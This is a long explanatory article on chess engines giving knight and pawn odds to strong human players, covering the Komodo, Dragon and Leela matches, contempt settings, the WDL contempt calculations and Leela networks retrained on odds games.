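Neuman and Smerdon both kept the pawn structure solid or locked, traded pieces and won the endgame. Trading helps the side with the extra knight. Not counting kings and pawns, a knight-odds game starts with seven pieces against six, and after six even trades the human has one piece and the engine has none. But the human must keep some pawns, because a king and a knight cannot force mate. Wirig ran into this problem in his last game against Dragon, which ended in a draw by repetition. He still had his extra knight at the end, but each side had only one pawn left and he had about half a minute on his clock.

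Smerdon's pawn sacrifices carried the same risk. They worked quickly in some games, but the one in game 5 left him with 77 more moves to play.

The Finegold match is a useful check because *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match* (Smith and Kaufman, 2022) includes all six games. Finegold scored 2.5 points in the four games where the centre was locked for much of the time, and 1.5 in the two that began with the open moves 1.e4 e5, a slightly higher rate. A locked position can also work against the side with more material. In game 4, Finegold was a knight up for a pawn, but he could only shuffle his king while Dragon's queen moved back and forth on the queenside. Blass wondered why Dragon had allowed the repetition so easily, although Stockfish's analysis gave a draw in the longer line as well.

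Trading queens fits the results better. Finegold's three wins all came after a queen trade, and both his draws ended with the queens still on the board. But in the game he lost, he also traded queens and had the Stonewall pawns on c6, d5, e6 and f5. Dragon broke through with its e-pawn on move 28 and won two pawns. Finegold gave the knight back for a pawn on move 48 and lost the endgame.

It is hard to tell whether the trades caused the wins. A player who is already winning can force trades more easily, and any long win with an extra piece is likely to include some. Nobody played a series in which the same grandmaster traded at every chance in half the games and kept the pieces on in the rest. Neuman's games come closest to this. He drew two before he found his plan and won three after it, but he was also learning how Komodo played.

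Even the overall result is uncertain. Dragon scored one third of the points in 21 games, but by the usual calculation its true scoring rate against these opponents could have been anywhere from about 18% to 49%. That range runs from 260 Elo points weaker than the grandmasters to almost equal. Smerdon's 5–1 win makes it more likely that the humans were ahead, although he played the older Komodo.

Engines that took the human's side provide some further evidence for trading. Before the Perelshteyn match, Ted Summers, a member of the forum, had Dragon give knight odds to four much weaker engines, with the same difference in thinking time as in the match. Dragon won 5–3 while running on a single processor thread, and Summers did not expect Perelshteyn to win against the full 32-core machine. Kaufman was doubtful, replying that most engines of about grandmaster strength undervalue trading pieces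 when a piece up. Perelshteyn then won 4–2 without an obvious blunder, which no human had managed in any earlier knight-odds match, according to Kaufman's report after the match.

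## Why engines built for even games play lost positions badly

A knight is a large handicap, and Komodo might have lost to good grandmasters however it played, but its play made their job easier. It allowed early queen trades, and in its last game against Smerdon it helped him lock the pawn structure. The causes lie in the engine's search, its evaluation and how programmers decide which changes to keep.

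### The best reply and the likely reply

Suppose a losing engine has two moves to choose from. The first sets a trap, which is worth +0.4 to the engine if the human gives the natural reply and −0.9 if the human finds the refutation, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1. The second is a quiet move that leads to −0.7 whatever the human does. Alpha-beta search values each move by the opponent's best reply, so it scores the trap at −0.9 and plays the quiet move.

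Now let $m$ be the probability that the human misses the refutation. On average the trap is worth

$$0.4m - 0.9(1-m) = 1.3m - 0.9,$$

which is more than −0.7 when $m > 0.2/1.3 \approx 0.154$. The trap is therefore the better move against anyone who misses the refutation more than about 15% of the time. Against a player who misses it half the time it averages −0.25, or 0.375 points per game, compared with 0.15 for the quiet move.

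In a level position the same trap would usually be a mistake. If the quiet move is worth 0 instead of −0.7, the trap is the better choice only if the human misses the refutation more than 69% of the time. An opponent of similar strength will rarely miss it that often, so an engine loses little in normal chess by assuming the best reply. The assumption does much more harm when the engine's position is already nearly lost. A deeper search can even make the choice worse, because it finds refutations that a shallow one overlooks.

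Games between two copies of an engine nearly satisfy the assumption. In an exchange with Ed Schröder in *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (2020), Kaufman reported a very fast match in which Komodo 14 gave itself knight odds. The side without the knight won one game, drew one and lost 998. In an earlier test, which Kaufman described in the forum thread *13 years of computer chess* (2015), the latest Komodo at the time gave a knight to the older Komodo 8 and managed three draws in 404 games. Against unrelated engines the handicap had seemed much smaller, at about 700 Elo points, though the conditions differed. Kaufman's explanation in 2020 was that it is much harder to give odds "to someone who knows everything you know".

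The tree above gives the same result. An opponent with the same search finds the refutation, so $m$ is close to zero and no trap works. These scores show how much the odds giver depends on the opponent's mistakes, but not how many good traps Komodo passed up, which nobody seems to have counted.

Changing the search gave mixed results. Komodo's second search mode, Monte Carlo tree search, belongs to the same family as Leela's PUCT. In the thread on the Finegold match, Kaufman wrote that this mode plays better against humans at rapid time controls but worse against "simulated humans".

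### Small errors near the bottom of the scale

The calculation above treats move values as exact. An engine's evaluations contain errors, which matter more when all the moves have nearly the same score. The numbers in the following table are invented. The "real" columns give the results each move would bring against a particular human, and the last two columns give an engine's estimates.

| Move | Real win / draw / loss (%) | Real expected score | Estimated win / draw / loss (%) | Estimated expected score |
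|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp attack | 2.0 / 2.0 / 96.0 | 0.030 | 1.2 / 1.6 / 97.2 | 0.020 |
| Quiet defence | 0.4 / 3.2 / 96.4 | 0.020 | 0.4 / 2.8 / 96.8 | 0.018 |
| Queen trade | 0.2 / 2.0 / 97.8 | 0.012 | 0.4 / 3.6 / 96.0 | 0.022 |

No estimated score is off by more than 0.010, or one point in a hundred games, but the engine still chooses the queen trade, the worst of the three moves, and gives up 60% of its remaining chances. After three choices this bad in one game, it has about 6% of its original chances left.

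In a level position with real scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.42, the same errors would change those scores to 0.540, 0.498 and 0.430, and the engine would still pick the best move. A network's errors can also be much larger in positions unlike those it learned from, such as ones with missing bishops.

In lost positions, the scores of engines like Leela bunch together because their scale ends at certain loss. Komodo's scores do not bunch in the same way, because a score in pawns has no such limit and a hopeless position can be −3 or −10. But they can still fail to show which of two bad positions gives a human more chances to go wrong, most clearly when the choice is whether to trade pieces.

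### Why trades help the side that is ahead

Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, used a ratio to argue against trades when behind. Being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four, although the difference is one in both cases. Four even trades turn the first into the second.

The textbook values are nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, which makes a full set worth 39. At knight odds the human starts with 39 points against 36, or 8% more. After the players trade queens, all the rooks and bishops, and one pair of knights, the human has 11 points against 8, or 38% more. An evaluation that only adds up the pieces gives the same three-point deficit before and after.

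Komodo's evaluation was more refined than that, but a game that Laskos posted in the 2015 thread shows how little it could react to trades. He had Komodo 9.1 play itself with the c2 and f2 pawns missing, and gave the side with all its pawns one hundredth of the other side's thinking time. The odds giver won one game, lost one and drew two. In the game it lost, it started a series of trades with a bishop move. Between moves 24 and 34, the two sides traded bishops, queens and all the rooks, leaving each with only a knight and pawns. The odds giver's evaluation went from −2.14 to −1.83 during these trades, and it was checkmated on move 74.

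There is some disagreement over whether avoiding trades also works against engines. Forum member M Ansari wrote in the 2025 thread that Leela's odds networks avoid trades unless forced, which works very well against humans but "probably not so well against other engines". Kaufman replied that the ratio argument applies against any opponent. He said the odds networks did far better than any normal engine when giving odds to bots trained on human games. He thought their lead was probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear.

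Those tests don't isolate the effect of trades, because the odds networks differ from normal engines in other ways. Some older experiments with Komodo come closer to doing so.

### Komodo's draw score and contempt setting

Until the summer of 2015, Komodo's only setting for such games was a draw score, which worked like Rybka's contempt with the sign reversed. The default of −7 made the engine only slightly reluctant to draw, as Lefler explained in *Return Match for Komodo* (2016).

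Laskos found that stronger settings had a surprisingly large effect. In matches of 500 games, he had Komodo give two pawns to a copy of itself with a sixth of the time:

| Draw score of the odds giver | Draw score of the receiver | Odds giver's lead (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −21 |
| 0 | +50 | −65 |
| −75 | +50 | +12 |

A receiver that aimed for draws gained 44 points, and an odds giver that avoided them gained 77. Kaufman suggested that when the receiver aims for draws and the odds giver is neutral about them, both will accept a repetition once the receiver's lead has shrunk to less than half a pawn, so the odds giver loses its chance to win from a nearly level position. If he was right, the draw score helped mainly in games where Komodo had already recovered most of its deficit.

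Kaufman (2015), in *What will be the score of knight odds match vs. FM Bolzoni?*, wrote that Komodo would not lose once its score was close to zero, and that the problem was "how to play when we are still totally lost". For the match against Bolzoni, a FIDE Master rated 2187, the team extended the contempt setting so that Komodo also avoided trades, especially of queens. Kaufman added later in the thread that Komodo had no special evaluation for knight odds and no opening book. The team just set contempt much higher than usual and chose White's first move in each game for variety.

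Kaufman was less certain about pawn structure, because open positions suit a computer but also lead to trades. He found little theory on the question, since most grandmasters resign when they lose a piece for nothing. When the new setting became public in Komodo 9.2, it also favoured open positions, according to Lefler.

Laskos tested the new setting at odds of the c2 and f2 pawns, again with two copies of Komodo and much less time for the receiver. Kaufman, in *13 years of computer chess*, thought these tests more relevant to human opponents than his own matches against other engines, because a negative value made the receiver look for trades, as a human would. Each figure is the odds giver's lead in Elo after 1,000 games:

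| Odds giver's contempt | Receiver's contempt 0 | Receiver's contempt −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25 | −25 |
| 25 | +40 | −8 |
| 50 | +70 | +24 |
| 75 | +63 | +45 |
| 100 | +50 | +26 |

The sampling error is nearly 20 points either way, which is too large to tell from the table whether 50 or 75 is better. But a moderate setting clearly beats zero, and a receiver that looks for trades does better at every value. Both players are engines, so the results support Kaufman's side of the later argument with Ansari, though not conclusively, because contempt also changes how an engine treats draws.

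Too much contempt hurt Komodo's results. When Kaufman had it give knight odds to an engine called Nebula 2, it scored worse with contempt set to 150 than to 100 or zero. He thought Komodo played too passively at 150 because it was avoiding exchanges. An engine can avoid an exchange by retreating, but a retreat creates no threats.

Kaufman planned to use 75 in the next match, which Neuman won 4–1 at the same odds of c2 and f2. A year later Komodo won a return match 3.5–0.5 without the b2 and e2 pawns. The choice of pawns probably mattered more than the settings. Tsvetkov (2017) argued in *Can Komodo give knight odds in standard chess to a master?* that with c2 and f2 missing, the centre almost always becomes closed and symmetrical, which spares the human a lot of calculation. Kaufman wrote that at that time no grandmaster had won a game at any other two-pawn handicap.

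Contempt was not enough for knight odds, although Kaufman saw no need for a special engine after the return match because contempt did "just what is needed to beat humans". In July 2017 Komodo, using a contempt of 150, gave a knight in three slow games and lost them all to a FIDE Master named Gilden, who was almost 75 and rated 2114.

### What engine tests reward

Programmers of ordinary engines keep a change if it wins more test games. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), a post on a computer-science blog, Kaufman tuned Rybka's evaluation by "field testing" in 2008, which helped produce the large jump in strength to Rybka 3. In *Komodo*, a thread about that engine's progress against Rybka, he later promised that a new version would gain at least 40 Elo points, because the team's tests at very fast time controls showed a gain of more than 50.

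Test games may start from openings that favour one side, but they rarely start with a knight missing. An engine that loses a piece during a test game usually loses the game to an opponent of its own strength, and better play from that point on would hardly change the score. Testing therefore gives programmers little reason to keep a change that improves play in lost positions.

Kaufman ran into this problem after the match with Gilden. In *Can Komodo give knight odds in standard chess to a master?*, he agreed that a knight was a much larger handicap than two pawns and that Komodo's evaluations understated the difference, but he did not know how to correct them "without losing elo points". Another player in the thread, rated about 2100, thought that engines fail to complicate the game as a grandmaster would when a knight down. As far as he knew, nobody had improved results in ordinary engine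 games with such a change.

Progress in normal chess carried over to odds games to some extent. A version of Rybka close to Rybka 3 had lost all four games at knight odds to FIDE Master John Meyer. Komodo won one, drew one and lost one on the first day against Bolzoni, whose rating was less than 100 points lower than Meyer's. Komodo's contempt setting may account for part of the improvement. Dragon's later win over Nakamura at two-pawn odds is stronger evidence that an engine that is better at normal chess is also better at giving odds.

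Engines can rank differently at odds than in normal chess. Schröder (2021), in *Komodo-Dragon-2 vs Stockfish 14 at knight odss*, tested Dragon and Stockfish at knight odds against opponents rated about 2700 to 2730. Stockfish did relatively poorly, although it was at least as strong as Dragon in normal chess. Kaufman did not think the contempt setting explained this, since Dragon's default of 8 could add only about one percentage point to its score.

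### Why engines were poor stand-ins for grandmasters

Komodo's results at odds depended on the opponent, which limited the value of testing it against other engines. Shortly before the Neuman match, Komodo gave the c2 and f2 pawns to Rybka 2.3.2a, a version from 2007, and won 27–13 at two minutes plus one second a move, a score equivalent to a lead of 127 Elo points. Gersenson calculated a performance rating of 3150 and wrote that this did not bode well for grandmasters rated 2500. At that rating, Komodo would be expected to score about 98% against Neuman, but it scored 20%.

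In *Next Komodo vs. GM handicap match*, Gersenson later recalled that Kaufman's tests against Rybka 3 had also suggested Neuman would lose badly. He thought the position proved easy for a human after some practice. Neuman played the same starting position five times in a row, and between the two days he talked to Movsesian, probably about how to play it. Rybka could not learn from its losses in this way.

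Blass had doubted the calculation before the match. By the same logic, he wrote, Komodo could beat every grandmaster at blitz while giving knight odds, since it scored 50% at those odds against engines that were better than any grandmaster. He suspected that old engines became extremely weak once they had a large material advantage. Kaufman thought this went too far, and that the old engines just kept playing normal chess and would allow huge complications to improve their evaluation by a hundredth of a pawn. Blass answered that this is a mistake against any opponent, because a player who is far ahead should win slowly and safely.

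If they were right, engines also misplay the winning side of a handicap game, and for much the same reason. A safe advantage and a risky one can have the same evaluation in pawns. Komodo did well against Rybka partly because Rybka allowed the complications that Neuman learned to avoid.

After the Gilden match, Kaufman had the same version of Komodo give knight odds to Fritz 11, an engine he would have backed in a match with Magnus Carlsen, the world champion. Komodo won 13–7, usually with a strong attack on the king. It had never come close to such an attack against Gilden. Tsvetkov objected that Komodo had used four processor cores and Fritz only one, and Kaufman admitted that Komodo would probably have lost on one core. The time control was also three times as fast as against Gilden. Even so, these differences can hardly explain why Gilden, a much weaker player than Fritz, won every game.

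Self-play gave a more realistic estimate of what a handicap is worth. Kaufman had suggested in 2015 that it might, because humans also avoid the chaotic positions that arise between unrelated engines. The matches allow a rough check. Komodo was rated about 900 points above Smerdon but lost 5–1, the expected score for a player rated 280 points below the opponent, so the knight was worth about 1,180 points in that match. The same calculation for Neuman's five games gives 1,080 points for two pawns.

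| Handicap | Against unrelated engines | Self-play | Against a grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns c2 and f2 | about 350 | 450 to 830 | about 1,080 |
| Knight | about 700 | more than 1,000 | about 1,180 |

The lower two-pawn figures come from Laskos's very fast games. The figure of 830 comes from about 400 games that Kaufman played at ten minutes plus three seconds and reported in *Some handicap results and conclusions*. A handicap tends to be worth more Elo points at slower speeds, and the last column depends on only eleven games and on ratings from different lists. But the order is the same in both rows, with unrelated engines furthest from the human result.

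In self-play at knight odds, the odds giver loses almost every game, so the results can't show whether a change to it is an improvement. A useful test opponent needs to make mistakes where humans do. By 2025 Kaufman had such opponents in the bots trained on human games. He saw little difference between giving odds to a human rated 2500 and giving them to a bot of equal strength in normal chess.

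## 2023 to March 2024: Leela with a model of a weaker opponent

Leela gained its own contempt setting, called WDL Contempt, in July 2023 with version 0.30 of Lc0. Komodo's contempt had been a set of preferences, mainly for avoiding draws and trades, but WDL Contempt has no rule about either. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, the project's version notes, describes it as an Elo-based transformation of the network's output and lists odds play among its uses. Lc0 replaces the network's win, draw and loss probabilities with those for a game in which Leela is stronger by a chosen number of Elo points, and the search uses the new values.

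### What the ratings mean

The user enters two Elo values. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, Contempt is the simulated Elo advantage, and WDLCalibrationElo is the rating of Leela's side, adjusted for the time control. A third setting is the draw rate that the network predicts from the normal starting position. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) gives this rate as 0.65 for recent networks from one training run and 0.43 for those from an older run. Without this correction, the same Elo values would affect each network differently.

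*Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a Lichess post, shows how the ratings change the evaluation of a single game. Setting the calibration to 2800 lowered the estimated chance of a draw, because even the best humans make more mistakes than Leela. Adding a Contempt of 100 in Black's favour raised Black's winning chances and lowered White's, but the graph of the game kept its overall shape.

Neither rating makes Leela play worse, because the search still finds tactics far beyond the stated level. In version 0.30 the ratings were not literal, because Leela converted them with a model suited to top engine matches, which start from nearly decisive openings. To simulate a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300, users had to enter 2750 and 2550. Version 0.31 corrected this. A given amount of Contempt has less effect when the calibration is higher.

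The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler used Contempt to look for aggressive openings, and his *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* explains how to configure it. Extreme settings can lead to absurd play. One reader replied that with the calibration at 1800 or 2200, Leela spent moves 5 to 8 walking its king to d2, c3 and c2. The developers later described ratings below 2200 as unusable in version 0.30. Sadler also pointed out that the setting assumes wild, tactical play is best against a weaker opponent, but whether it is depends on the strengths of both players.

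### The centre and width of an evaluation

Lc0 changes the three probabilities by way of a centre and a width. Imagine the result of a game as a number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, where anything above +1 is a win, anything below −1 is a loss, and the rest is a draw. With a logistic distribution of centre $\mu$ and width $s$, the probabilities of a win and a loss are

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-\mu)/s}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1+\mu)/s}}.$$

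Solving these equations recovers the centre and width from the network's output:

$$s = \frac{2}{\ln(1/W - 1) + \ln(1/L - 1)}, \qquad \mu = \frac{s}{2}\left[\ln(1/L - 1) - \ln(1/W - 1)\right].$$

A centre of +1 means a 50% chance of winning, as in Leela's displayed scores. The width measures sharpness, or how easily the game could go either way. ChessEngineLab, in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, used $s^2$ as a sharpness score after hearing from a Leela developer working on Contempt. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, noticed that the score is a rescaled version of the draw parameter in an older rating model. Oliver Roese replied in the same thread that $WL/D$ ranks positions in the same order. A position is therefore sharp when both sides have real winning chances and a draw is unlikely.

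Contempt moves the centre in favour of the stronger side, and the calibration changes the width. The table below shows a simplified version of the calculation for two lost positions, which raises the centre by $s^2$ and then multiplies the width by 1.2. These amounts are illustrative, since Lc0 derives its own from the Elo settings.

In the sharp position, the network gives Leela a 2% chance of a win and an 85% chance of a loss. The width is $2/(3.89 - 1.73)$, or about 0.93, and the centre is −2.61. Shifting the centre by $0.93^2$, or 0.86, moves it to −1.75. With the width unchanged, the chance of a win rises to $1/(1 + e^{2.75/0.93})$, or 4.9%.

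| Step | Sharp position: win / draw / loss (%) | Expected score | Quiet position: win / draw / loss (%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 2.0 / 13.0 / 85.0 | 0.085 | 0.2 / 19.6 / 80.2 | 0.100 |
| After moving the centre | 4.9 / 25.9 / 69.2 | 0.179 | 0.3 / 26.9 / 72.8 | 0.138 |
| After widening | 7.8 / 26.0 / 66.2 | 0.208 | 0.8 / 29.8 / 69.4 | 0.157 |

In the network's own output, the quiet position's centre is −1.58, a whole point higher than the sharp position's. But the sharp position is more than twice as wide, so its centre moves five times as far and ends up higher. An engine with this setting that is already losing will sometimes give up more material if doing so makes the position sharp enough.

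The same arithmetic discourages many trades. When ChessEngineLab removed the queens and rooks from an equal position, the sharpness score fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In the simplified calculation, that would halve the benefit of Contempt.

Contempt is still a crude model of a human. It treats two positions with the same win, draw and loss probabilities alike, even if one contains a trap that people usually miss. PUCT also still favours the opponent's best reply. In the earlier choice between a trap and a quiet move, Leela would therefore reject the trap if the refutation remained the best reply after the transformation and the search had time to find it.

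### Why Contempt needs a long search

Contempt changes the network's values but not its policy. The policy comes from games between equals, so it gives a low probability to many of the risky moves that Contempt would favour. Contempt can affect such a move only after the search visits it.

Suppose the policy gives a promising sacrifice a probability of 0.5%. By default, Lc0 scores an untried move 0.33 below the current evaluation and sets the exploration constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ to 1.75. The sacrifice gets its first visit roughly when its bonus covers that difference:

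$$1.75 \times 0.005 \times \sqrt{N} = 0.33,$$

which takes about 1,400 visits. The search then needs many more to confirm that the sacrifice is the best move, and if the follow-up also depends on unlikely moves, each of them causes a similar delay. Leela Chess Zero recommended at least 10,000 nodes per move for this reason. With a much shorter search, Leela mostly plays the usual moves from its policy, whatever the Contempt setting.

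### The first LeelaKnightOdds bot

In November 2023, the Leela Chess Zero project launched LeelaKnightOdds, a Lichess bot that anyone could play against with an extra knight. The project's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* describes the set-up. The network came from training run T81 and had no special training for odds. It ran on a mobile RTX 4090 graphics card at about 25,000 nodes per second.

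The bot simulated a player rated 3300 against one rated 2800, so its Contempt was 500. The developers had told Sadler that even 400 was extreme, but he had used it with a calibration of 2700, where it has a stronger effect. The bot chose its first six moves partly at random to avoid repeating openings. The developers intended it for players rated above 2400 and expected it to perform at about 2600 at 5'+3".

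Kaufman (2023), in *LeelaKnightOdds*, reported early results of ten wins and a draw for the bot in one day of slow blitz against players rated over 2350 on Lichess, including himself. He thought the bot was losing games because some of its random openings were bad. The team added a three-move opening book, and the bot won all 15 of its games the next day.

Kaufman wrote that at knight odds, alpha-beta engines play "correct" chess, trying to win a pawn here and there and hold a draw, while Leela "just plays for mate". Sadler noticed the same contrast in normal chess. When he gave Stockfish or Komodo a position from one of Leela's Contempt openings, they abandoned the attack and played for a worse endgame that they could hold.

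By early 2024 the bot had played more than 1,800 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its performance against strong players:

| Time control | Games | Lichess rating | FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, 5'+5" or slower | about 200 | 2800 | 2630 |
| Blitz, 3'+2" to 5'+3" | about 140 | 3000 | 2700 |
| Bullet, 1'+1" | about 180 | above 3400 | no estimate |

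In bullet, the bot had won 178 games and drawn two. The developers warned that few opponents had FIDE ratings above 2500. The games were also casual, and most players probably had not prepared a plan against the bot. By this time it used a newer network, a Contempt of 450 and less randomness in the opening.

### Where ordinary networks broke down

Knight odds turned out to be one of the easier handicaps for these networks. In the first tests, in 2023, Leela still played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly without bishops. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* later reported that Leela's play had deteriorated quickly as more pieces were removed. When the missing pieces included bishops, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the resulting weaknesses in its pawn structure.

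In a common opening plan, White plays g3 and puts the king's bishop on g2, where it guards f3 and h3, the squares the pawn used to protect. If White has no king's bishop, g3 leaves those squares weak on the side where White usually castles. A network that values the move as though the bishop were still on the board will overestimate White's position.

Self-play may explain why bishops caused more trouble than knights. A knight can jump out and be captured while all the pawns are still at home, but the bishops start shut in behind their own pawns. A bishop can disappear from f1 with the e- and g-pawns unmoved only if an enemy piece captures it there, which must be rare in the opening. In nearly all the training positions with those pawns at home and most other pieces on the board, the bishop would have been there too, so training would have taught the network little about how the pawns should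 stand without it. The project has not published counts that would confirm this.

A better opponent model can't fix this kind of mistake. Weak squares next to the king that the missing bishop can't guard are a disadvantage against any opponent, even if a beginner exploits them less often. Contempt also starts from the network's own probabilities, so if $W$ is too high and $L$ too low because the network has missed a weakness, the transformed values will be too optimistic as well.

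The tuning of the later bots supports this explanation. The developers found that the best Contempt settings for larger handicaps were close to those for knight odds, yet Leela played the larger handicaps much worse. If the opponent model had been the only problem, a suitable setting should have helped more. The choice of network also mattered, and some networks played certain handicaps well enough for the project to add bots for rook odds, queen odds and queen-for-knight odds in early 2024.

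Even so, the claim about missing bishops depends on how the developers interpreted the games. They did not publish a comparison of the network's output in the same positions with and without a bishop. Larger handicaps are also harder for any engine, but that would explain worse results better than it would explain neglected pawn weaknesses.

Kaufman found signs of a similar problem in Komodo Dragon. He tested two versions limited to a rating of 2700, one with its neural network and one without. They were about equally strong in normal chess because the version with the network searched much less, but the version without it did much better when it received a knight. Kaufman thought the network's evaluation was probably not much better than the old one in abnormal positions, so it no longer made up for the shorter search. The test does not rule out another explanation, that a longer search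 is more useful to a player who is defending an extra piece against an attack.

### Navara against Leela

David Navara, the top-ranked Czech grandmaster, gave LeelaKnightOdds its first public test against an elite player on 30 March 2024. He was 65th in the world, with FIDE ratings of 2669 in classical chess, 2701 in rapid and 2688 in blitz. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) announced ten games on Lichess. Leela would play White, starting alternately without the b1 knight and the g1 knight. One aim was to find out how much time a strong grandmaster needs for an even match at knight odds.

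For the match, Leela ran on four RTX 4090 cards with a newer network called BT4. The provisional settings were a Contempt of 200 and a calibration of 3200. Kaufman (2024), in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, thought Navara was perhaps the ideal opponent for Leela because he had extensive experience of Chess960 and would be used to unfamiliar starting positions.

Navara also prepared thoroughly. Sadler, who had commentated on the match, reported in *GM David Navara* (2024) that Navara had played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and worked out solid ways to develop his pieces. Navara tried to keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. Smerdon had beaten Komodo with much the same approach.

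Navara won 7–3, with six wins, two draws and two losses. After winning the first two games easily, he shortened the time control to give Leela better chances.

| Games | Time control | Navara's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5'+3" | 2–0 |
| 3 to 6, 9 and 10 | 3'+2" | 4.5–1.5 |
| 7 and 8 | 3'+1" | 0.5–1.5 |

He won four games, drew one and lost one at 3'+2". This result became a useful comparison in December 2024, when Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost six games and drew four against a retrained network at the same speed, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

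Navara's loss at 3'+2" came in game 4, the first in which he failed to reach an open or stable position. Sadler thought Navara's advantage was as large as ever, but Navara was running out of time. On move 39, Leela pushed a pawn to d5 and let Navara's e-pawn capture it. This opened the e-file, where Leela gave check with one rook and then brought the other rook behind it. Sadler thought Navara was still winning, but "walking on a tightrope".

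Navara offered a trade of rooks, and Leela accepted. It then advanced a pawn to g6 with check, which drove the black king to f8 and trapped it on the back rank. Leela recaptured on d5 with its c-pawn, opening a bishop's diagonal to an undefended knight on a6. It captured this knight on move 45 and won the other one four moves later. Navara had taken some pawns in return, but his king was too badly placed for them to help, and he lost on move 63.

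Leela opened the centre and set Navara several problems in a row when he had only seconds to solve them, so its success did not depend on one obvious blunder. Contempt should raise the value of moves like 39.d5, though Leela might have played the same move without it.

In game 6, after a sharp opening, Navara had a knight and pawns against Leela's pawns. He shut the white king out of his position so completely that Leela could draw by stalemate after giving away its last pawns that could still move. In game 8, Navara left a bishop hanging, perhaps his only real blunder of the match, but held the draw with a rook and knight against a queen.

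In most of the other games, Leela got no attack. Navara anticipated its pawn advances, blocked them and traded the right pieces, and in game 10 he did this while playing faster than the engine. The bot's usual opponents had found it much harder to contain. In the previous month it had scored 505 points from 551 blitz games without the b1 knight. Sadler had studied some of its earlier games and found that it used its pawns to gain space and restrict the opponent's pieces. It also often traded off an opponent's active piece so that only passive ones remained, which its pawns could squeeze more easily.

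### Why the result fell short of the estimates

Leela's score against a player rated 2688 gives a performance rating of about 2540 under the Elo formula, 160 points below the team's estimate for blitz. Ten games are too few to rule out luck, because an evenly matched player with the same share of draws would score at least seven points about one time in ten.

In *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (2024), Kaufman suggested that Navara's preparation had helped, or that ratings from normal chess do not predict odds games accurately. He thought Leela had played "a bit too 'normally'", perhaps because it rarely reached openings with serious attacking chances. The team switched off its opening book for the last four games, but Kaufman could not tell whether that made a difference.

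A week later, he wrote that using BT4 had been a mistake. It was stronger than the older T82 network in normal chess but seemed weaker at knight odds. After the team went back to T82, the bot's performance on Lichess rose above 3000 at 3'+2" and above 2900 at 5'+3".

If Kaufman was right about BT4, further progress on normal positions had not improved Leela's play in games that began without a knight, and may even have made it worse. But the evidence is weak, because the later opponents were different and had probably prepared less than Navara. The announced Contempt was also lower than the 450 the bot had used earlier in the year, although the changes in version 0.31 make the two numbers hard to compare.

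Kaufman's revised estimates after the match were more cautious at slower speeds. He thought a well-prepared, motivated opponent would need a FIDE rating of about 2700 for even chances at 3'+2", 2500 at 15'+10" and 2300 in classical chess. The last two figures are only 75 and 25 points above his 2022 estimates for Dragon. He may have made the two sets of estimates differently, but they suggest that Leela's attacking style had gained much less against prepared opponents with time to think than its blitz results implied.

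## Autumn 2024: networks retrained on games that start a piece down

Contempt gave Leela a rough model of a weaker opponent, but its network had still been trained on games between equals with all their pieces at the start. In 2024 several volunteers on the project began training networks on odds games instead. By December the bot was beating players of Navara's strength at 3'+2", the speed at which Navara had beaten it in March.

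### How the developers made the networks

The volunteers fine-tuned an existing network, continuing its training on new games so that it kept most of what it had already learned about chess. According to Marcogio9, in these games the Contempt version of the bot gave knight odds to an engine that imitated strong human play.

Joshi puts the number of training games at about 200,000, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero, which started from random weights. Kaufman (2025), in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, gives a range of 100,000 to 500,000 for the various odds networks. He thinks training one from scratch would take millions of games, though the resulting network might be stronger.

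In the same forum thread, a team member called Lucario6607, who had generated many of the games, explained that the two sides never switch colours. The side with the missing piece can be played by an ordinary Leela network or an earlier odds network, so one odds network can help produce the training games for the next.

As in self-play, training adjusts the policy to predict moves and the value to predict results, but the two players are now different. The policy learns to predict the moves of a strong engine playing a piece down and those of the imitation human, including the bad ones. The value learns to predict how often the odds giver wins or draws against this kind of opponent.

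The earlier example was a choice between a trap, worth +0.4 if the human misses the refutation and −0.9 otherwise, and a quiet move worth −0.7. If the imitation human misses the refutation in half of the training games, the results after the trap average −0.25. Contempt could not distinguish between the moves in this way, but a network that has learned this average will prefer the trap before it starts searching.

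Blass gave a chess example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, a thread that Kaufman started in December 2024. In a well-known position from a game by the old Soviet program Kaissa, Black is in check and can either block with a rook, which loses the rook, or move the king, which allows a forced mate. The mate begins with a queen sacrifice, which a human might overlook. Kaissa gave up the rook, and so did Komodo Dragon when Blass tried the position, even in its Monte Carlo mode. Blass believed that LeelaKnightOdds would move the king, but he did not report a test.

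### The imitation humans

Marcogio9 did not name the engine that played the human's part. Kaufman later listed four networks that the team used before some members made their own: Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2.

Maia has the same basic design as Leela but learned from human games on Lichess. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, describe nine versions, one for each hundred rating points from 1100 to 1900. In the best case, Maia's choice matches the human's actual move in 53% of positions, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. Maia 2200 came later, from another developer.

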